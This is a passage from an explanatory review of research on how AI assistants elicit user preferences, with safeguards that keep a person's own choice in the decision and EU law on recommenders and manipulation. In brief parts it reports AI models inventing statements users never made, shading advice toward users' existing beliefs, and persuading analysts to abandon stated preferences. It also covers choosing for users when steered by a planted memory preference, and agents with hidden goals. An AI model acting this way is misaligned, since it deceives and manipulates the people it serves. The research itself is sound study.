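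Participants found answering the model's questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring. Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed what people wanted. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had answered the model's questions or written a paragraph on their own. This is some evidence that the questions didn't change people's preferences, but it compares only group averages. If a question about health made some people more interested in health articles and others less interested, the changes would cancel out.

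### Teaching a model to ask

Researchers can train a model to ask better questions instead of relying on a prompt. This takes thousands of conversations, so they usually replace the user with another language model, which answers from a list of wishes. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) generated 25,500 combinations of a simulated person and a task, then repeatedly trained a model on the questions that made a good response to that person more likely. In an evaluation after two rounds, its responses were preferred to the original model's on 72 percent of tasks. Dou and Liu, in *TO-GATE*, object that such self-taught methods have trouble keeping their questions relevant.

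*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google that trains a model to ask questions by working backwards from a complete profile of a person's preferences. One film viewer's profile, for example, includes favorite genres, kinds of humor, favorite directors and a limited interest in animated musicals. A language model sorts these details from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then delete the details one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each deletion gives a training example, in which the model sees the remaining profile and learns to ask the question that would recover the missing detail. In use, the model starts with an empty profile and asks about genre before moving on to directors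 and humor.

A language model wrote the profiles from real people's film ratings in MovieLens, and a simulated user answered the questions. After up to ten questions, the researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised the Gemma model's score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU.

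These scores measure how much of a profile the questions recovered, not whether the viewer would get better films. The model also learned to ask general questions before specific ones, which feels natural in conversation but isn't always the most useful order. For example, a restaurant assistant that asked about cuisine, price and atmosphere before allergies would leave the most important question until last.

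### A limited number of questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to learn as much as possible from a few questions. They took detailed written descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description of the image. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

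When allowed one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the details missing from 78 new descriptions, and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. Neither recovered more than 15 percent without asking questions, so training had improved the questions rather than the guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details.

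The researchers then tested the two models with 76 real people over 456 rounds. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They answered 2.81 questions per round on average with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. They still read and wrote more with the trained model, because its questions and their answers were longer. The extra detail also brought the generated images closer to the photographs. Similarity, as measured by a program, rose by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one, though a gain that small might be hard to see.

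This study shows that training an AI on simulated users can help real users. However, the participants were describing a picture in front of them, so questions about it had definite answers they could check. Someone who wants a picture for her living room may not know what should be in it until she sees a few.

### Learning from other people's tastes

Unlike these trained models, the CAPE system introduced in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly keeps a probability for each possible preference. CAPE is meant to learn how new users, about whom an AI knows nothing, like to have things explained, for example with jokes or formal definitions.

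CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together. Suppose that half of readers are casual and half are formal, and that 80 percent of casual readers and 20 percent of formal ones like jokes. The percentages for stories are the same. If a new reader says she likes jokes, the probability that she is casual rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the probability that she likes stories rises from 50 to 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), although nobody has asked her about stories. CAPE can choose the question with the highest expected information gain about whether she is casual or formal.

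The researchers tested CAPE on four sets of problems, using only simulated users, 50 per problem. The system could ask about 5 of 15 possible preferences, and each user cared about only 2 to 4. A language model then wrote an answer to suit the user's predicted preferences. In the table, a score of 0 represents an answer written with no knowledge of the user, and 100 represents one written with complete knowledge. One baseline asked nothing and used the population's average preferences. The other was a much larger language model trained to ask questions through *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with a score at the end.

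| Problems | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73 | 71 | 77 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Social situations | 82 | 71 | 87 |
| Common sense | 72 | 55 | 78 |
| Average | 76 | 69 | 81 |

CAPE beat reinforcement learning, the result Bose and colleagues emphasize, but so did asking nothing on three of the four sets. CAPE's five questions added about 5 points over the population average, and choosing the questions well accounted for only a small part of that gain. In a separate comparison, what the system inferred from each answer mattered more than which questions it asked: five well-chosen questions closed 24 percent of the gap between the population average and complete knowledge, and five random ones closed 21 percent.

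The benefit of asking depends on the user. In one illustration, the reinforcement-learning model asked two users with opposite tastes the same five questions, and found one of the first user's three preferences and none of the second's. CAPE changed its questions when the second user rejected a conversational tone, and found all three preferences for both users. But CAPE's inferences depend on how well one preference predicts another. A reader who likes both jokes and formal definitions is unusual, so her answer about one will mislead CAPE about the other unless it asks about both.

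### When to ask and when to proceed

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize when they don't need to ask. In one kind of task, a group is choosing an apartment, and the model doesn't know which of two options one member ranks higher. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the missing ranking, the model should ask for that ranking. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commute requirements, asking about tastes won't help, so the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

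The benchmark has 4,320 such tasks, which also cover meetings, allocating objects and matching people. A program worked out the right response to each, and no human users took part. In half of the tasks, the right response was to act immediately. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, got 93 percent of all decisions right. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it should have acted, so it failed about 14 percent of those tasks and under 1 percent of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on tasks where it should have acted.

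The models did better when the prompt specified what a response had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference. On 2,160 of the tasks, this raised Astra's accuracy from 93 to 98 percent and Claude's from 86 to 94. Part of the gain came from specifying the response's contents, and the rest may have come from making the models work out what they would do after each possible answer to a question.

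The benchmark's rule is stricter than one based on the value of information. A model must ask whenever the missing ranking could change the best choice, even if one ranking is very unlikely or the two apartments are almost equally good. An assistant that is 99 percent sure Dana wants Thai food should normally book it, but this rule would require it to ask. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recognize an irrelevant question, but not whether it can weigh a small benefit against someone's time.

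The models also had an exact list of the remaining possibilities. When a user wants something vague, such as an "original" essay, an AI has to work out the possibilities itself. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten ways of judging whether an essay fits a description, then scored the description from 0 to 100 by how much the ten differed. Their tool asks for clarification if the score is 65 or more. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a way of measuring the quality and then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it makes a proposal and invites the user's own suggestions. In a study of 62 people, the scores for 50 descriptions broadly matched how open to interpretation participants found them, with a correlation of 0.74. But a vague wish doesn't always need a question. If one essay is the most original in all ten senses, the tool could recommend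 it without asking what the user meant.

### How questions distort the answers

All of these methods treat an answer as evidence of what the person wants, but the evidence gets worse if she is tired. In the image study, participants answered a median of only three questions per round, although the researchers had offered a bonus for good results. If someone quits, the assistant can at least detect how little information it has, but if she says "no preference" to end the conversation, it will record indifference.

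Simulated users don't get bored, so training a model on them may not discourage pointless questions. Bose and colleagues describe how the reinforcement-learning model asked eight simulated users the same first three questions, even though the users had different preferences. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference, and the model never changed its approach.

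A menu can also leave out what someone wants. Suppose Dana would like Ethiopian food, which isn't among the assistant's four cuisines. She says no to Asian food, then picks Mexican when the choice is Mexican or Italian. The assistant now gives Mexican a probability of 1. Further answers can't correct this, because Ethiopian started at zero and Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so it stays at zero. If Dana would have typed "Ethiopian" into a search box, the menu has kept her from expressing her preference.

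CAPE has this weakness because it can ask only about preferences on its list. Open-ended questions reduce the problem, since people can answer however they like, but each question still sets the subject. Asking about someone's hobbies is unlikely to reveal that she hates long articles. Holter and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people focus on the aspects of a choice that come up early or stand out, and leave others unexplored.

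Leading wording makes an answer look more informative than it is. Suppose half of diners want Italian food, and an assistant asks, "Shall I book that lovely Italian place again?" Everyone who wants Italian says yes, but so do 40 percent of those who don't. A yes means only a 71 percent chance that the diner wants Italian. An assistant that takes the answers at face value will be certain what the diner wants and will count the question as providing a full bit of information. Wording matters most when the preference is constructed, as with the bets in Slovic's casino experiment.

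A measure of clarity won't detect whether a question has led someone to a clear answer that isn't what they wanted. Holter and colleagues showed participants conversations in which someone explained a vague description step by step. Ratings of the explanation's openness to interpretation fell by 1.94 points on a five-point scale when it became more specific, and rose by 0.73 when it introduced a new aspect halfway through. But participants judged how many meanings remained, not whether the remaining one was what the speaker had wanted. A leading question could therefore score very well on this measure, because it narrows the possibilities quickly.

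People may also invent an answer because they were asked. If an assistant asks Dana to rate the importance of ambience from 1 to 5, she may say 4 without ever having thought about it. An invented 4 does more damage in a system like CAPE, which will use it to infer other preferences. The simulated users of CAPE and of Google's method say they have no preference when their profile doesn't contain one, so tests with them can't show how often real people would make something up. The assistant could ask Dana again a few days later in different words, since an invented answer is less likely to stay the same, but that takes more of her time.

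The AI can also invent the user's answers. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the reinforcement-learning model began to refer to earlier statements the user had never made, and the simulated user accepted them. A person might object, but she might also say nothing, particularly if the invented wish sounded reasonable. Researchers who test only on agreeable simulated users could mistake these inventions for skillful questioning.

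## Which safeguards keep a person's own preference in the decision?

Even if Dana's assistant asks good questions, its proposals can change what she wants or stop her from saying it. Designers can make this less likely by changing when the AI makes proposals, what it presents and who controls it, and European law sets some limits. Most experiments on these safeguards measured factual or professional judgments, but the one on letting people choose their own recommendation algorithm measured how people feel about risk, which is a matter of taste.

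### Deciding before the AI speaks

Dana could name a cuisine before the assistant mentions any restaurant. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed less to other people after writing down their own answers, and stating a preference first might also make people less likely to conform to a machine's suggestions.

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people stop and think before they can accept an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs showed the advice only after people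 had made their own choice, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

| Design | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with a forcing function | 27% | 57% |

People followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48 percent of the time with forcing and 64 percent without it. Even with forcing, they did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right, falling from roughly 72 to 67 percent correct if calculated from the averages. Part of the effect may have come from people following the AI less in general. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

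*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible problems. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the image, and eight entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a problem, those who saw its findings immediately agreed 71 percent of the time, and those who diagnosed first agreed 65 percent of the time. The difference and the sample are small (p = 0.07 in a one-tailed test), but a second analysis supports the result. The AI showed a red flag only when its confidence reached 60 percent, so cases just above and just below that threshold were nearly the same apart from the flag. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported the problem by an estimated 24 percentage points among those who saw the findings immediately and 11 among those who diagnosed first.

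The radiologists who decided first also agreed less with the AI when it was right, which was a real drawback because this AI was more accurate than they were. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same pattern in earlier studies, where experts who decided first made less use of an AI that outperformed them.

This drawback should be smaller on matters of taste, where the AI seldom knows better, though Dana might miss a good suggestion about a cuisine she has never tried. The order of advice also mattered more when less was at stake. On problems that didn't need immediate care, the first group agreed with the AI's flags 76 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent. On critical problems, the rates were 67 and 65 percent. If tastes follow the same pattern, asking first would make the most difference to small choices such as dinner, where people also least want an extra step.

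Later tests give mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. They did especially badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues had found that forcing significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice only among participants who scored high on enjoyment of thinking. Forcing may therefore do least for the people who most readily accept an AI's answer.

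Working alone first also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that, in an essay experiment, working alone before using a language model best preserved people's performance when they had plenty of time, but having the model from the start helped more under time pressure. People may also dislike the delay. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people handled the AI's mistakes best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings would probably drop them.

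### Holding on to a stated view

The radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's findings changed only about 5 percent of those that conflicted with its flags. But analysts who had already stated a preference to Anthropic's agent abandoned that preference 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. The radiologists saw red flags with no explanation, while the agent argued for its view and then offered to do the work. The analysts had also volunteered their views in conversation, which may commit a person less than entering a diagnosis on a form.

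Arguments that fit a person's own life are particularly hard to resist. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence, but tailored the arguments to some participants' circumstances. This raised the share who reconsidered their decision from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI. Some may have reconsidered for good reasons, since arguments about their own circumstances can be more relevant. But an assistant that asks about a person's life before recommending anything also collects the material for such arguments.

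Another drawback of telling the AI one's view first is that the AI may repeat it back. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference* (2026) summarizes research by Raphaël Raux on how models shade their forecasts towards what the user already believes. If the AI did this, Dana would feel sure of her choice without having received any independent advice. A system could avoid this by recording her answer but hiding it from the model until the advice is ready. She could then compare the two, and could at least see if she later changed her mind.

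### Giving a reason before acting

Renée Richardson Gosline's group at MIT tested a different safeguard, which they call a *playback*, in field experiments with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. According to the summary of the research, people said why they were following an AI's recommendation, so they had already seen it. The conference report's opening letter says that people stated "their own rationale before acting", which sounds as if they formed a view before seeing the recommendation.

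The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that playbacks reduced uncritical reliance and improved accuracy without taking much longer, but it gives neither the sample size nor the size of the improvement. The bank's own account, CommBank (2026), contains no figures either. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline describes a related experiment in which small delays or prompts to review AI-written content helped people catch more errors. These results are encouraging, but comparing playbacks with deciding first would require the missing figures.

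The MIT summary also reports that people were often more accurate when the AI's input came first, which Gosline thinks may be because they switched to editing. This is a reason to let the AI go first on tasks with a right answer. It offers little guidance on matters of taste, because a person can edit a dinner plan well without considering whether she wanted Italian food.

A playback might not protect a preference anyway, because people can repeat the assistant's reasons as their own. Anthropic's analysts often explained their choices with the agent's arguments. If Dana had to say why she was accepting the Italian restaurant, she could repeat the assistant's point that it has a table at seven. Asking what she would have chosen without the suggestion might work better, though nobody seems to have tested this.

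What people reflect on probably matters. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that asking people to consider their own confidence hardly changed how well they judged when to rely on AI. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases. Participants got no AI advice, advice they could click to see, advice shown automatically, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI advice could reduce bias, depending on its design and the bias involved, but it sometimes gave people a plausible reason for a poor choice.

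One of those biases was the *decoy effect*, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. For example, a restaurant might list a slightly worse set menu at the same price as the one it wants to sell. Diners who choose without an AI can still be influenced by this, so a choice made before the AI responds isn't necessarily closer to what the person wants.

### Hearing both sides

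The agent gave Anthropic's analysts the best case for only one option, chosen by a coin flip. If it had argued for both, the coin flip would have had much less influence. *From Evidence to Decision* explores a version of this idea called *evaluative AI*, in which a system offers evidence for and against the options a person is considering instead of recommending one.

Two-sided advice is still only a proposed safeguard for preferences. No published experiment seems to compare it with one-sided advice and check whether people end up closer to what they privately wanted beforehand. A two-sided answer can still steer people if it puts one option first or gives it the better arguments. It also takes longer to read, and someone who has no view may just want a recommendation.

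Current models can explain both sides of a decision, but a user's other preferences may stop them from doing so. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave five models 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When a model's memory contained nothing relevant, it picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3 percent of answers. When the memory included a preference for short answers, that rate rose to 38 percent for Gemini and 33 percent for DeepSeek, but only to 3 percent for Luna. Planting a misleading preference in the memory had a larger effect, raising DeepSeek's rate to 95 percent and Gemini's to 80.

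A user who asked for short answers probably didn't mean that the model should choose her insurance. By following that one preference, the model left out others that mattered more. In one test, producing the answer in two stages reduced the share of answers that decided for the user from 60 to 15 percent for DeepSeek and from 35 to 5 percent for Gemini. These tests measured what models wrote, so they don't show what users would have chosen.

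### Marking which decisions belong to the person

An agent could also separate the decisions it can make alone from those that depend on what the user values. Dana's assistant might check opening hours and compare routes itself, but ask Dana before choosing between a quiet restaurant and a cheap one. An analyst's agent could mark the choice of productivity measure as partly a question of values.

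Sharma and colleagues created labels for similar replies. One covers replies that send users back to their own values, for example by asking "What matters most to you here?" Another covers replies that decline to decide or stress that the choice is the user's. Researchers can use these labels to count such replies, but the counts don't show whether people then act more on their own preferences. Telling users that the decision is theirs changes little if the AI has just argued at length for one option.

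The nearest experimental evidence comes from a study of AI plans, which list the steps an agent intends to take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both didn't help further and may have been worse. Yet participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful, which is another sign that user ratings are a poor way to choose a safeguard.

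An agent often fills in a person's preferences by making assumptions. A plan for Dana's evening may assume that she would rather eat early than travel further, and she can't correct that assumption until she sees it. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which splitting a data analysis into editable goals and assumptions helped people check and steer the result. Anthropic's analysts lacked something like this, but both studies tested how well people supervise a task, not whether the result matched their values.

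The agent must also recognize which decisions depend on values before it can mark them. If it marks too few, it will keep making the user's choices for her, but if it marks too many, she may start approving them without reading them.

### Choosing the algorithm

Users could also choose which system advises them. An online shop, for example, might let customers replace its own recommender with one that works only in their interest. This protects people only if they can tell which recommender serves them better. Schleef (2026) tested this in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* with 284 people in the United States, using lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10.

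He first measured each person's attitude to risk by asking how much certain money she would want in place of an even chance of $10 or nothing. In each of the next 20 rounds, she chose from a list of ten lotteries. One algorithm selected and ordered the lotteries by how much she would value them. The other, the "platform" algorithm, also considered what each lottery would cost a company to provide:

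platform score = value to the person − average payout ÷ 10

The value runs from 0 for getting nothing to 1 for a certain $10. A very cautious person might value an even chance of $10 or nothing at only $2.50. For her, two other lotteries would score as follows under the formula Schleef uses for attitudes to risk.

| Lottery | Value to her | Average payout ÷ 10 | Platform score |
|---|---|---|---|
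| $5 for certain | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| An even chance of $10 or $5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The second lottery never pays less than the first and may pay more, but the platform's algorithm ranks it lower because it costs more. The algorithm exploits her preference for safety to offer her something cheap.

Participants using the platform algorithm chose lotteries with an average payout about $0.70 lower than with the better algorithm, worth about $0.57 less to them given their attitudes to risk. They partly adapted by looking further down the list and taking the top lottery only 21 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent under the better algorithm. But they spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either algorithm.

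After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants could influence which one they used for the last ten. They saw them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". Each person received $1 and set the odds on a slider that had no preset position. Choosing 50–50 was free, and each percentage point away from it cost 2 cents, so guaranteeing either algorithm cost the whole dollar. On average, people paid 14 cents towards the better algorithm, counting payments for the worse one as negative. That is enough to raise its chance from 50 to 57 percent.

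People only slightly favoured the algorithm that served them, and the amount they paid was only weakly related to how much they had gained from it. A person's gain, time saved, attitude to risk and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3 percent of the differences in payment. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

His design makes this conclusion less certain. Only one of the last ten choices could count towards the bonus, so if the better algorithm was worth $0.70 more per choice, paying a dollar to raise the chance of getting it from 50 to 100 percent would add only 35 cents to the expected bonus. Schleef calculates that nobody could expect to gain money by paying. Even someone who knew which algorithm was better should have chosen the free 50–50 odds, unless she found that algorithm less tiring to use. A small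 payment therefore doesn't show that she couldn't tell the algorithms apart. Letting people pick either algorithm for free would be a clearer test, and telling some of them what each one was designed to do would show whether a plain description helps.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires some online services to offer users a choice of recommender system, and the AI Act of 2024 restricts manipulation by AI.

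| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If they offer several options, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. | Since February 17, 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling. | Since late August 2023 for the first services the EU designated |
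| AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody may supply or use AI that relies on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. | Since February 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI must allow human overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override its output. | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

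*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would have applied to high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026, but an amending law delayed it, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). There are now two later dates, the first for these high-risk uses, which the Act lists, and the second for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

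Each rule leaves a large gap. Article 27 doesn't require a platform to offer more than one option, and small companies are exempt. Article 38 guarantees an alternative, but the platform may keep profiling as the default, and many people never change a default. An alternative without profiling also may not be closer to what someone wants. It lets people avoid a system that studies their behavior, whereas Schleef's better algorithm needed to know users' preferences to serve them. An assistant that only books restaurants may not count as an online platform, since the Act defines a platform as a service that stores its users' information and makes it public.

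Article 5 could cover agents with hidden goals, like those in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, if they caused enough harm. It wouldn't cover an assistant that honestly recommends Italian food, no matter how many people gave up Thai food as a result. Article 14 mainly concerns the people who oversee a system. It should help a recruiter notice that she is relying too heavily on an AI's ranking of applicants, but it doesn't require her to ask applicants which job or hours they would prefer.

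None of these four articles gives people a general right to say what they want before an AI recommends or decides something. The closest EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with a person's consent, that person has the right to express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. They can use these rights after the machine has decided, but the company doesn't have to ask what they want beforehand.
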